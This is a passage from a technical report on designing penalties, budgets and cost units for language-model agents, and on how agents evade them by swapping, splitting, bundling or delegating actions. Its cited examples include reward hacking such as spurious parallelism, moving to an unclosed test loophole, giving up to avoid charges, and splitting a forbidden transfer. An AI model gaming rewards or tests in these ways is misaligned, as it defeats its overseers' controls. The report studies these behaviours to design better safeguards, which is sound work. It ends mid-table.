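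However, the price alone may not produce the budgeted policy. At exactly 1 point per deletion, the disk agent does equally well by always deleting, always overwriting or mixing the two in any proportion. Just below 1 point it always deletes, and just above it never does, so no fixed penalty makes the 20% policy the only best choice. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of goals that includes constrained problems can't be written as a fixed reward for each state and action.

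This exception is narrow. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for when later rewards count for less. With one budget, then, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state and can behave elsewhere as if it faced an ordinary price.

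Many budgets for language-model agents cap each attempt rather than the average across attempts. The same model covers these budgets if the designer counts each attempt that exceeds the cap as one violation and allows no violations. The matching price is then a large penalty for exceeding the cap. Calls below the cap incur no penalty, but each one uses up allowance that the agent might need later. An uncounted action uses up none, so it has the same advantage as under a per-action penalty.

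### What a ceiling gains and loses

Under a penalty, the number of calls an agent makes depends on how much it expects to gain from them. If the penalty is 1 point per call, the agent will make 30 calls whenever they add more than 30 points to its expected reward. A cap of 5 calls holds however much the agent expects to gain from making more. This certainty is valuable if calls are paid for from a fixed account or could overload a server. A cap also saves the designer from having to work out how large the penalty should be.

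A loose cap causes less reclassification than a penalty, but only because it doesn't restrict the agent. If a task needs three calls and the cap is five, λ is zero and the agent gains nothing by using a substitute. A penalty, by contrast, applies from the first call of every task.

A cap gives an agent no reason to avoid a wasteful fourth call when it is allowed five, and it blocks a sixth call even if that call would have solved the problem. A per-action penalty would discourage the wasteful call and permit the useful one if the designer set it well.

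A lower cap on actions would lose more successes on some tasks than on others. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang et al., 2026) tested agents with a limit of 100 external actions, such as running a search or a command, per task. One was a simple agent, built on DeepSeek-v4-flash, that alternates between reasoning and acting. Of its attempts that took 61 to 100 actions, 24 of 170 succeeded on a set of research questions and 34 of 98 on a set of software repairs. If it had behaved the same way under a limit of 60, it would have lost about 4% of its successes on the research questions and about 20% on the repairs. An agent that knew about the lower limit might have worked differently.

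Tight allowances can also damage training. The penalty that Abdelaziz and colleagues used applies only to calls beyond a reference solution plus 50% slack. They retrained a 4-billion-parameter model without the slack, and again without any penalty:

| Version | Multi-step tool use | Customer service | General tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
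| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On two of the three tests, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that on complex tasks, some calls beyond the reference solution are legitimate, such as those that gather information. The penalty discouraged these calls, but a hard cap at the same level would block them.

A budget may also continue to affect a model after it is lifted. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes "length-overfitting" in models trained under rigid token budgets, which often kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems even when they later had more tokens available.

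Moonshot addressed this by switching the budget on and off during training. In one phase, correct answers to problems that the model already solved often enough earned their reward only if they stayed within a token budget. The other phase had no budget. This cut the output of an earlier Kimi model by 25 to 30%, with little effect on its performance. CARE-PO also avoids holding easy and hard tasks to the same budget, by having a language model estimate a reference budget for each task.

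### How the unit determines the escape

Suppose a task requires 12 lookups in a paid database, and the designer caps the agent at 5 calls to save on fees. If one call can include 3 lookups, the agent can stay under the cap by making 4 calls, and the designer still pays for all 12 lookups.

Other limits invite other escapes:

| Limit | How the agent can meet it | Calls | Steps in sequence | Lookups |
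|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One lookup at a time | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 calls | Bundles 3 lookups into each call | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 lookups per call | Splits one large call into four | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 steps in sequence | Makes 4 calls at once, three times | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 lookups | Can't do all 12 | At most 5 | At most 5 | At most 5 |

A limit on the number of calls encourages agents to bundle them, a limit on the size of calls encourages agents to split them, and a limit on sequential steps encourages parallel work. Only the limit on lookups reduces the fees, but it also leaves the task unfinished unless the agent can find the other seven facts in a way the designer didn't count.

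Whether bundling and parallel work are escapes depends on why the designer set the limit. Bundling saves money if each call has a fixed fee, and parallel work saves time if a user is waiting for the answer. But if the fee is charged for each lookup, neither saves money, so both are escapes.

Abdelaziz and colleagues count calls rather than steps so that correct parallel calls don't look excessive. A model therefore also can't lower its penalty by packing calls into one parallel step. Their training runs had a separate limit of 10 assistant turns, and a model could fit more calls into that limit by making them in parallel, but they report no model exploiting either the penalty or the turn limit.

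### How far the units diverge in practice

Agents with the same action limit can use very different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues gave every agent they tested on software repair a limit of 100 external actions, but calls to the agent's language model didn't count toward it. With GPT-5.6-luna as the underlying model, the simple agent made a median of 15 model calls and used 128,000 tokens per task. An agent that kept a separate plan and history for each part of the task made 86 model calls and used 1,075,000 tokens, about 8.4 times as many. It also repaired fewer programs, 22.3% compared with the simple agent's 60.3%.

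The agent that made more model calls was following the method its designers had built, and nobody had trained it to use fewer actions, so it wasn't evading the limit. But the result shows how much work a designer can leave uncounted by limiting only external actions.

Counting turns comes closer to the real cost. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analyzed 600 published attempts by coding agents, where a turn is one round of calling the model and running whatever tool it requests. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool outputs explained 4%. Some of this relationship is automatic, because an attempt's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. But an attempt with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much, because the model reprocesses the growing transcript at every turn. Overall, cost rose roughly as the number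 of turns to the power of 1.23.

The same data give a reason to be cautious about capping turns. The tenth of attempts with the fewest turns had a median of 36 turns and a median tool output of 655 tokens, compared with 168 turns and 334 tokens for the tenth with the most. Agents that took more turns were reading less at a time, so an agent under pressure to take fewer turns could read more in each. The data can't show whether this would happen, because the collection leaves out attempts that reached their turn limit.

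Even tokens are an imperfect unit. Providers can store the results of processing the start of a transcript, and they charge much less for text they can reuse this way. In Kumar and Pandey's simulation, 98.6% of the tokens the models read were reusable, so counting them all at full price would overstate the cost of an attempt about sevenfold. The factor drops to 2.4 if the storage works only 75% as well.

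An agent could therefore use fewer tokens but spend more money. Suppose its transcript is 100,000 tokens long and, as Kumar and Pandey assume, reused tokens cost a tenth of the full price. Rereading the transcript then costs as much as 10,000 new tokens. If the agent removes 20,000 tokens from the beginning, the stored results no longer match, and it has to pay full price once for the remaining 80,000. That is 70,000 more than it would have paid for rereading the whole transcript. Each later turn saves the equivalent of 2,000 new tokens, so the agent needs another 35 turns to break even. If it finishes sooner, removing the tokens will have increased its total cost.

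The number of agents working in parallel is a poor guide to the time they save. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as orchestrators, which divide a task among other agents, called subagents. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The orchestrators weren't allowed to do any of the work themselves and earned no reward for running subagents in parallel. The gap between the number of subagents and the time saved could simply reflect poor planning.

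### Do agents exploit the choice of unit?

There is much less evidence that agents take advantage of these differences. A model in the simulated bank split a forbidden transfer into two smaller ones, but that was a single example. In Kumar and Pandey's data, a more common response to a size limit was to make a narrower request. Coding tools sometimes cut off a long output, usually with a suggestion for how to continue, such as a narrower search. After a cut-off with such advice, 76.9% of the agents' next actions were narrower requests, compared with 44.0% after a cut-off without advice.

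The agents were mostly doing as the tool suggested, although this looks like splitting. A narrower request may also reduce how much the agent retrieves, if it returns only what the agent needs. It would count as an escape only if the agent retrieved the same material piece by piece, and the data don't show whether any did.

The clearest case of an agent exploiting a count comes from Kimi K2.5, and it involves a bonus and not a budget. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey, considers Kimi the clearest public example of a model trained to coordinate other agents. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. Early in training, an orchestrator may settle into doing everything alone, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. The full reward was

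λ₁ × parallelism bonus + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the result.

The bonus allowed what *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator earns the bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot added the reward for finished subtasks to prevent this. It also reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, so that only the quality of the result counted by the end. *Kimi K2.5* classes the behavior as reward hacking but gives no example or frequency, so it is unclear whether it occurred in training, or how often. An orchestrator could also exploit the subtask reward by handing out trivial subtasks that are certain to be finished.

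Moonshot also chose a unit for its budget that gives no credit for useless subagents. It limits critical steps, which it defines as

the sum over all stages of (the main agent's steps + the steps of the longest-running subagent).

In the lookup example, an orchestrator might use one step to send out four subagents, each with three lookups. That is 1 + 3 = 4 critical steps, compared with 12 for an agent working alone. If one subagent gets nine lookups and the others get one each, the count is 1 + 9 = 10, and adding idle subagents doesn't reduce it.

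If the orchestrator sends out four more subagents to repeat the same 12 lookups, the number of critical steps stays at 4, while total steps rise from 13 to 25 and the database fees double. Critical steps are a good unit for a designer who wants fast answers, but they leave out most of the computing cost.

Moonshot wanted the orchestrator to respond to this limit, so it built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within a fixed number of steps and tool calls. It didn't tell the model to work in parallel, but parallel work increased as training went on. In broad web searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. A limit on sequential steps should have this effect, but the bonus also encouraged parallel work, and *Kimi K2.5* doesn't separate the two effects. The response achieved Moonshot's aim of greater speed, so it wasn't an escape.

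Speedup can be easier to inflate than the number of critical steps. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate speedup as total steps divided by critical steps, and warn that redundant subagents can raise it. In the lookup example, the four useful subagents give a speedup of 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25. Adding the four redundant ones raises it to 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25, although the answer arrives no sooner.

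Wu and colleagues therefore rewarded only correct final answers. They didn't reward speedup or penalize steps or tokens, so the agents had no per-action penalty to evade. A separate judge evaluated each subagent's report to determine how much the reward should affect that subagent's training. Compared with giving every subagent the same credit, this raised accuracy on a set of difficult web searches by 2.49 percentage points and cut critical steps by 24.5%.

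## Which definitions of the charge resist reclassification?

A charge resists reclassification if it penalizes any two actions with the same effects equally, whatever category they fall into. A charge on deletion alone fails this test because an agent can destroy the same files by overwriting them, without penalty. But few substitutes have exactly the same effects. An agent that leaves one byte of each file intact has technically done something different, so a useful test also has to cover actions with nearly the same effects.

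### A limit on what switching can gain

The condition below, and the limit that follows from it, are this report's own derivation and do not come from the literature. Let r(a) be the task reward for action a, c(a) the charge on it, and d(a, b) the distance between the effects of actions a and b. For every pair of actions, the charges must satisfy

|c(a) − c(b)| ≤ L × d(a, b),

where L is a fixed number. If two actions have identical effects, the distance is zero and the charges must be equal.

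An agent that switches from a to b changes its score by

[r(b) − r(a)] + [c(a) − c(b)] ≤ [r(b) − r(a)] + L × d(a, b).

If a has the higher task reward, the first bracket is negative, so the agent can gain at most L × d(a, b) by switching.

In the disk example, let the distance between two actions be their difference in harm, and let the charge be 1 point per unit of harm, so that L is 1. Deleting and overwriting each do 4 units of harm, so the distance between them is zero, and an agent that switches from deleting (10 points) to overwriting (9 points) loses 1 point. If it spares a little of each file and does 3.9 units of harm for the same 9 points, the limit is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which is still a loss. Compressing does no harm, so its distance from deleting is 4 and the limit is −3 + 4 = 1, which is exactly what the agent gains by compressing.

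The condition also means that to get from a charge of c to no charge, the agent has to change the effects of its behavior by at least c ÷ L. Going through a long series of near-substitutes doesn't help, because the condition also applies between the first and the last. A smaller L would require a larger change, but here L must be above 0.75, the rate at which the agent starts to prefer compressing.

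A charge can meet this condition and still be useless, for example if it is zero or the same for every action. The choice of the distance d also matters. If d counts every difference between outcomes, two deletions that leave different log entries are some distance apart, so their charges may differ. The chemical plant that chose toxic waste over oxygen was charged consistently by mass, but mass was the wrong thing to measure.

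Measurement errors loosen the limit. If the meter can misread the harm of any action by up to e units, the charges on two equally harmful actions can differ by up to 2 × L × e. The disk example tolerates some error, because at 1 point per unit, overwriting beats compressing only if the meter records less than 2 of the 4 units of harm that overwriting causes.

### What tax lines show

A charge on a category violates the condition at the category's edge, where the charge jumps even though the actions on either side are nearly alike. Economists call this jump a notch. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) gives several examples from tax law. When the United States taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, which led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for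 up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

In one tax model, a good is a bundle of two characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and its style, and the tax rate jumps when one of them passes a set level. A buyer who would have chosen slightly more than that level loses almost nothing by dropping to it, and saves the difference in tax. Buyers therefore bunch at that level, and goods just above it disappear from the market.

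A government that could set a separate rate for every possible good would never want a notch, because it could replace the jump with a steep, continuous rise. Some of the buyers who had bunched at the line would then move into the gap above it, where they would be better off and pay more tax. With only two rates, some notch is generally worth having despite the bunching. The best difference between the two rates is smaller than it would be if nobody bunched, and, other things being equal, the line should go where few buyers would move across it. An earlier working paper by Kleven and Slemrod, *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation*, contains a rule much like the condition above: the closer two goods are in their characteristics, the smaller the difference between their tax rates should be.

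The comparison has limits, because these governments want to raise revenue with as little distortion as possible, whereas an agent's designer wants to change its behavior. Gillitzer and colleagues also discuss pollution, where the aims are closer. If the government can measure pollution, taxing it solves the problem directly. Otherwise, it has to set a threshold based on something like engine size and should expect manufacturers to build engines just below it.

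A designer who charges for only some kinds of action should draw the line where few uncharged actions can achieve the same result as the charged ones. Charging for deletions but not edits works poorly, because an agent can erase a file's contents by overwriting them, which counts as an edit. Charging for all changes to files but not for reading them works better, because reading a file can't free the space it occupies.

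### Charges that add up the same by any route

The condition compares single actions, so it doesn't rule out splitting or bundling them. For example, a flat charge per action satisfies the condition, but an agent can still pack five deletions into one script and be charged only once.

A charge avoids both problems if it equals the change in a quantity that depends only on the state. Let Φ(s) be the value of the files that survive in state s, which is 4 at the start and 0 once the agent has destroyed them. Each step adds

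Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the agent's reward, where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over a whole rollout, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The agent loses 4 points whether it destroys the files in one command or a hundred, and whether it deletes them all or overwrites half.

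A drawback of charges of this form is that they don't change which policy is best for the agent. This follows from research on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn faster, ideally without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

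Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, apply it to a simplified version of the cyclist that rode in circles. If the cyclist gets 3 extra points for each step in the right direction, it earns more points by riding in a circle than by reaching the goal. If it also loses 3 points for each step back, a full circle earns nothing extra.

This seems to leave a designer of penalties stuck, because a charge that is immune to splitting can't change which policy is best. The way out is through the final state. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the total reward of an episode with n steps as

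original total + γ^n × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The agent can't affect the starting state, so only the middle term can alter its choices. Those choices are guaranteed to stay the same if the task never ends, or if it always ends in a state where Φ is zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats a nonzero final value of Φ as a source of bias. For a designer who wants to discourage damage, that bias is the only part of the charge that influences what the agent does.

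The table shows the disk agent's scores with γ equal to 1:

| Action | No charge | Final value counts | Final value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Overwrite | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Compress | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −4 |

With the final value set to zero, every option costs 4 points, even doing nothing, so the agent goes back to deleting.

Discounting creates another loophole. Suppose Φ is 0 while the files are intact and −4 once they are gone, and γ is 0.99. The agent loses about 3.6 points if the episode ends after 10 steps, but only about 1.5 if it ends after 100. An agent that collects its reward early and then delays the end of the episode therefore receives a smaller penalty for the same damage. Giving all steps equal weight prevents this.

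The quantity Φ also has to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for a Φ that doesn't change over time. If a designer revises Φ partway through a rollout, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the charge depends on when the damage occurs.

Finally, comparing the first and last states misses temporary harm. If an agent takes a website offline for an hour and then restores it, the two states match. To charge for temporary harm, the designer has to include a running total in the state, such as hours of downtime or money spent.

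### Charging for the consequence

If the designer can measure the harm, a charge on it automatically satisfies the condition. The charge also covers damage done by a helper program, provided it depends on what happens to the files and not, as in some impact penalties, on what the agent itself can still do.

A charge based on outcomes misses harm that occurs after the last measurement and harm that nobody thought to measure. Measuring outcomes is also most of the work of applying it. Software can easily check whether a file's contents still exist, but someone has to find out whether the owner needed them. Designers often charge for a type of action because they can't measure its consequences. Outcome-based rules for language models avoid some of this work by having the model judge the consequences, but then the protection depends on the model's judgment.

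### Charging for the resource, whatever its label

A designer who wants to limit expense can often measure it in money or time. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to coordinate tools ranging from a web search to GPT-5. A flat charge per call would treat a web search and a call to GPT-5 alike, and would encourage the model to hand the whole task to GPT-5 in one call. Su and colleagues instead based the charge on money and elapsed time. They converted the tokens that models read and wrote into dollars at commercial prices, so the charge depends on the size of a job as well as the number of calls.

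They also changed the available tools and their prices between training examples so the model would learn to respond to prices. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, the model scored 37.1% to GPT-5's 35.1% and was 2.5 times as efficient. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and still did better than an agent that used GPT-5 throughout. These results show that a charge on resources can produce a good model, but measuring how much reclassification it prevents would require a comparison with a model trained under a charge per call.

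Two details of the reward bring back some of the old problems. First, it rescales costs within each group of rollouts, giving the cheapest 1 and the most expensive 0. Rollouts with equal costs in the same group still get the same cost score, but a two-cent difference in one group can matter as much as a two-dollar difference in another. Second, the reward can include a user's preference for certain tools, measured by the number of calls to them. This part again depends on the tool's name, and a model could raise it with needless calls if the user gave little weight to cost.

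Charging an agent for time is harder than charging it for money because response times vary with network conditions and the load on the provider's servers. *MemPilot* (2026), a system that manages an agent's stored memories, therefore estimates time from a fixed delay per request and the amount of text the model reads and writes. When calls run in parallel, it counts only the slowest, and it then adds up the stages. This estimate varies less than measured time, but it is also a counting rule, so the agent is not charged for any delay the rule leaves out.

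A tight charge on resources can also deter useful work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a reward that discourages both long outputs and heavy tool use. Lowering the target for tool costs from 8 to 4 reduced accuracy by 3.14 points, apparently because the model cross-checked less. Raising the target to 12 or 16 improved accuracy by less than 1 point.

The larger problem with this design is that some harmful actions use hardly any of the resource. Deleting a folder takes a few tokens, so a charge on tokens would barely discourage it. The meter also does not record the time a user spends checking a doubtful answer.

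### Charging a whole family of substitutes

Where no single unit covers everything, the designer can charge for each likely substitute. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, did this for agents that research questions on the web. They point out that a charge on tool calls alone doesn't stop a model from writing more text to make up for searching less. Their reward is therefore

correctness × tool factor × token factor.

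Each factor compares a rollout with the most economical correct one in its group, and works out to

2 ÷ (1 + exp(x)),

where x is the proportional excess. A rollout with no excess gets 1, and one that uses twice as much gets 0.54. Suppose one correct rollout makes 10 calls and writes 4,000 tokens, while another makes 5 calls and writes 8,000 tokens. Under the tool factor alone, the second would earn 1 and the first 0.54. With both factors, each earns 0.54, so the model gains nothing by replacing calls with text.

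They trained a 30-billion-parameter research model on economical examples and then with this reward. On GAIA, its calls fell from 20.56 to 10.61 per question and its output from 7,378 tokens to 4,915, while accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. Both calls and tokens also fell on the other three benchmarks, so the model didn't reduce one by increasing the other. However, the main comparisons don't isolate the token factor, and the model might have reduced both under the tool factor alone.

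A weakness of the formula is that if one rollout in a group answers correctly without any calls, x becomes very large for all the others, and a correct answer that used a single search earns almost nothing.

The per-question token cap is also this type of charge, because it covers reasoning that a model moves past the closing marker. In both cases, actions outside the family still carry no charge. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three holes in a set of program tests, their models moved to the third. A family defined by a characteristic, such as "any action that makes a file's contents unrecoverable", holds up better than a list of commands because it also covers commands that don't exist yet. Gillitzer and colleagues give the same reason for writing tax laws in terms of characteristics.

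A charge that covers a broad family of actions also falls on harmless ones. If the designer tries to catch overwriting by charging for every file edit, the agent has less reason to fix typos. The designer also still has to choose a unit, and a charge per edit would encourage the agent to bundle several changes into one edit.

### Charging for everything that is not on a list

A designer can list what is exempt from the penalty and penalize everything else. Turner's whitelisting, which he developed before attainable utility preservation, does this with a list of permitted changes to objects. This protects more than a list of permitted actions would, because an agent permitted to edit files could overwrite them without penalty. With a list of changes, the designer can leave out the change from a full file to an empty one.

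In Turner's scheme, the agent assigns each object a set of probabilities, for example a 90% chance that it is a vase. When an action shifts probability from "vase" to "shards", the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that change is on the list of permitted changes. The designer can build the list by recording examples of acceptable changes. Each entry permits a change in one direction only, so the list can allow repairs without allowing breakages.

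Turner tested whitelisting in 100 random grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares, where agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With moderate errors in recognizing objects, the whitelisting agent broke none and completed every world. With the largest errors, it failed about 10 worlds. The test didn't examine whether an agent would look for an unpenalized way to break objects, so it supports the general approach more than the claim that whitelisting resists reclassification.

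A list of permitted changes has the advantage that omissions are usually safe. If the designer forgets a harmless change, the agent misses an opportunity, whereas a harmful action missing from an ordinary list of penalties goes unpenalized. The drawback is that the agent avoids useful actions until someone permits them. Another research group reduced this problem by letting the agent ask a person about a few changes outside its list.

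Several escapes remain:

- Permitted changes can combine into one that nobody meant to permit. The airline agent did this when it upgraded a ticket and then changed the flights.
- The agent ignores small shifts in probability that look like errors of perception, so damage that happens slowly enough can go uncharged.
- If the agent sets damage in motion and looks away, it may take the broken object for a new one when it looks back.
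- An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles may no longer count removing the tiles as a change.
- Kinds of object say little about information. A strong magnet can erase a hard drive, which is still a hard drive afterwards.

Turner was more troubled by a flaw he called clinginess. Like the agent that took the sushi off the belt, a whitelisting agent is penalized for changes that other people cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. The same feature means it is also penalized for damage done by a helper.

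### Granting savings only when the task succeeds

An agent can lower any of these charges by failing cheaply, which is why OTC-PO lets savings count only if the task succeeds. *xRouter* (2025), a system that decides which language models should handle a request, applies the same rule with the reward

success × (K − λ × total cost),

where success is 1 or 0, K is a bonus and λ is the price of each unit of cost. This works only while the charge is smaller than K, because a failure scores 0. If K is 1 and each dollar costs 0.1 points, a success that costs $12 scores −0.2, and the agent would do better to fail.

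Xie and colleagues showed how much this protection can matter by removing correctness from their reward. A second model of the same size then answered 13.6% of GAIA questions correctly, compared with 69.9% under the full reward, and its tool calls fell from 20.13 per question to 0.07. They describe its answers as immediate and empty. Although it almost stopped calling tools, it still wrote an average of 4,239 tokens per question, compared with 7,237 under the full reward.

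The effect was much smaller in *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve contest mathematics using code. Average accuracy on two contests was 60.2% without a reward for efficient tool use, 61.4% when all answers could earn that reward, and 62.6% when only correct answers could. The model made about six tool calls per problem under both versions of the reward.

Rewarding a model for avoiding penalized actions only when it succeeds doesn't always stop it from giving up on tools, as Ye and colleagues found with OTC-PO. The rule does even less to prevent substitutions that work. An agent penalized for deleting files can overwrite them instead, which frees the disk just as well, and still earn rewards for both completing the task and avoiding deletion. The rule also ignores penalized actions in failed attempts, so an agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless task early. The designer also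 needs a reliable test of success, since an agent that can fool the test can also earn the reward for avoiding penalized actions.

For these reasons, this rule works best alongside a broader charge. Su and colleagues combine it with a charge on money and time, while Xie and colleagues combine it with charges on calls and tokens.

### The designs compared

In the table below, E marks entries that rest on an experiment, and A marks entries that rest only on argument. Most of the experiments are indirect evidence. For charges on consequences, the evidence is the SafeLife tests and the programming model that trained on a complete set of tests. For resources, it is AutoThink's length penalty, which shortened the mislabeled reasoning but didn't eliminate it. For families, it is the three holes in the program tests, the per-question cap and the *SlimSearcher* model that stopped searching. The last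 design mainly addresses giving up, which is not a form of reclassification.

| Escape | Charge the consequence | Charge the resource | Charge a family | Charge everything unlisted | Savings only on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Mostly stopped (E) | Stopped if the substitute uses the resource (A) | Stopped only within the family (E) | Stopped if the change is unlisted (A) | Open (A) |
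| Splitting | Stopped if small harms count (A) | Stopped (A) | Depends on the unit (A) | Open to slow or combined changes (A) | Open (A) |
| Bundling | Stopped (A) | Stopped (A) | Depends on the unit (A) | Stopped (A) | Open (A) |
| Omitting or deferring | Open after the last measurement (A) | Open after metering ends (A) | Open (A) | Open if the agent looks away (A) | Open (A) |
| Delegating | Stopped if the meter covers the helper's damage (A) | Stopped if the helper's costs count (A) | Open unless included (A) | Stopped if the agent sees the change (A) | Open (A) |
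| Changing the label | Stopped (A) | Reduced (E) | Stopped if the family covers both labels (E) | Open if the agent redefines objects (A) | Open (A) |
| Giving up | Open (E) | Open (A) | Open (E) | Open (A) | Mostly stopped (E) |

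## How can training detect and correct a shift to substitutes?

A designer who tracks only the penalized action will see it become rarer and may conclude that the penalty worked. To find out whether the agent has switched to something else, the designer also has to count how often it uses the alternatives and measure the cost or harm that prompted the penalty.

### Measuring the shift

One simple measure is the substitution ratio:

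rise in uncharged substitutes ÷ fall in charged actions.

Suppose an agent deletes 40 files and overwrites 10 per 100 tasks. After the designer introduces a penalty for deletions, it deletes 8 and overwrites 38. Overwrites have risen by 28 and deletions have fallen by 32, so the ratio is 28 ÷ 32, or 87.5%. Deletions are down 80%, but the agent still destroys 46 files per 100 tasks, compared with 50 before.

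This calculation assumes that the penalty caused both changes. Substitutes can also become more common for other reasons. For example, some models began to reason more in non-thinking mode without any penalty on thinking. A second training run without the penalty provides a better baseline. If deletions stay at 40 in that run but overwrites rise to 30, the penalty explains only 8 of the overwrites, and the ratio is 8 ÷ 32, or 25%.

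The ratio also depends on the unit. If the agent replaces 32 deletions with four scripts that each destroy eight files, the ratio is 12.5% when the designer counts actions and 100% when the designer counts files.

A more serious problem is that somebody has to list the substitutes. If the agent starts moving files to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight, and nobody has listed this, the ratio is 0% and the penalty appears to have worked completely.

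*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows how this can happen in six toy environments, using a language model with only 135 million parameters. Each environment had a reward hack with two versions, only one of which a detector could recognize. Without a penalty, the model ended up using the detectable version at a high rate. Penalizing detected hacks didn't suppress the undetectable version. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this outcome, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

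The designer needs measures that don't depend on a list of actions, such as the number of files lost and the money spent per 100 tasks. If deletions and overwrites fall but the agent still loses about 50 files per 100 tasks, it has probably found an unlisted substitute. Cost and harm need separate measures because a substitute can lower one and raise the other. For example, a script that wipes a whole folder may cost less than individual deletions because it uses fewer tool calls, but it may destroy more files. The success rate is also useful because it shows whether the agent has given up.

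At least one of these measures should stay out of the reward, since training can teach an agent to influence any number that affects its score. Cursor discovered its model's shift from editing code to asking questions only because it was already tracking the model's edit rate.

### Limiting how far training moves the agent

Monitoring finds a substitute after the agent has started to use it. Designers can also keep the agent close to a policy whose behavior they already accept.

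*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behavior. In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, average speed was a good guide to commute times until an agent parked on the highway ramp, which human drivers rarely do. *Correlated Proxies* calls a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions of a "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

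Developers who train chatbots commonly penalize changes in the model's action probabilities, or how likely it is to choose each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

The difference matters because small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose one action permanently corrupts a database, and the base policy takes it in 1% of steps. If training raises this to 2%, the action probabilities barely change. But the chance that the database is still intact after 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%, so the agent spends much more time with a corrupted database. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee that the trained policy's true reward will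 be at least as high as the base policy's.

Their method maximizes

proxy return − λ × √χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² (chi-squared) measures the change in occupancy:

χ² = the average of (new share ÷ old share − 1) over everything the new policy does.

Suppose the disk agent makes a single decision. Its base policy deletes files 50% of the time, overwrites them 1% of the time and compresses them 49% of the time. If training moves 40 percentage points from deleting to overwriting, √χ² is about 4.0. Moving the same amount to compressing gives about 0.8. The penalty is five times as large for overwriting because the base policy rarely overwrites files.

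However, if the base policy had overwritten files 49% of the time and compressed them 1% of the time, these figures would be reversed, and the penalty would discourage compression, the harmless option. This method protects against substitutes that the base policy rarely used, even if no one has listed them, but not against ones it already used often.

It also comes with a guarantee. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

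gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a move to compressing is guaranteed to improve the true reward when it raises the proxy by more than about 0.5 standard deviations. A move to overwriting would have to raise the proxy by more than about 2.4 standard deviations for the same guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes did. The designer also has to know the correlation, and in some environments no policy can reach the required gain.

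Large environments have too many states and actions to count, so a second network learns to distinguish the two policies' behavior. Its output estimates how much more common each state and action has become.

### How well the limit works

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, a grid world and a chatbot. The pandemic reward left out political costs, and the insulin reward emphasized the price of insulin. In the grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to it to be watered. The table shows the median true reward in every environment except the chatbot. Higher is better, and both limits are measured with χ².

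| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Limit on action probabilities | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
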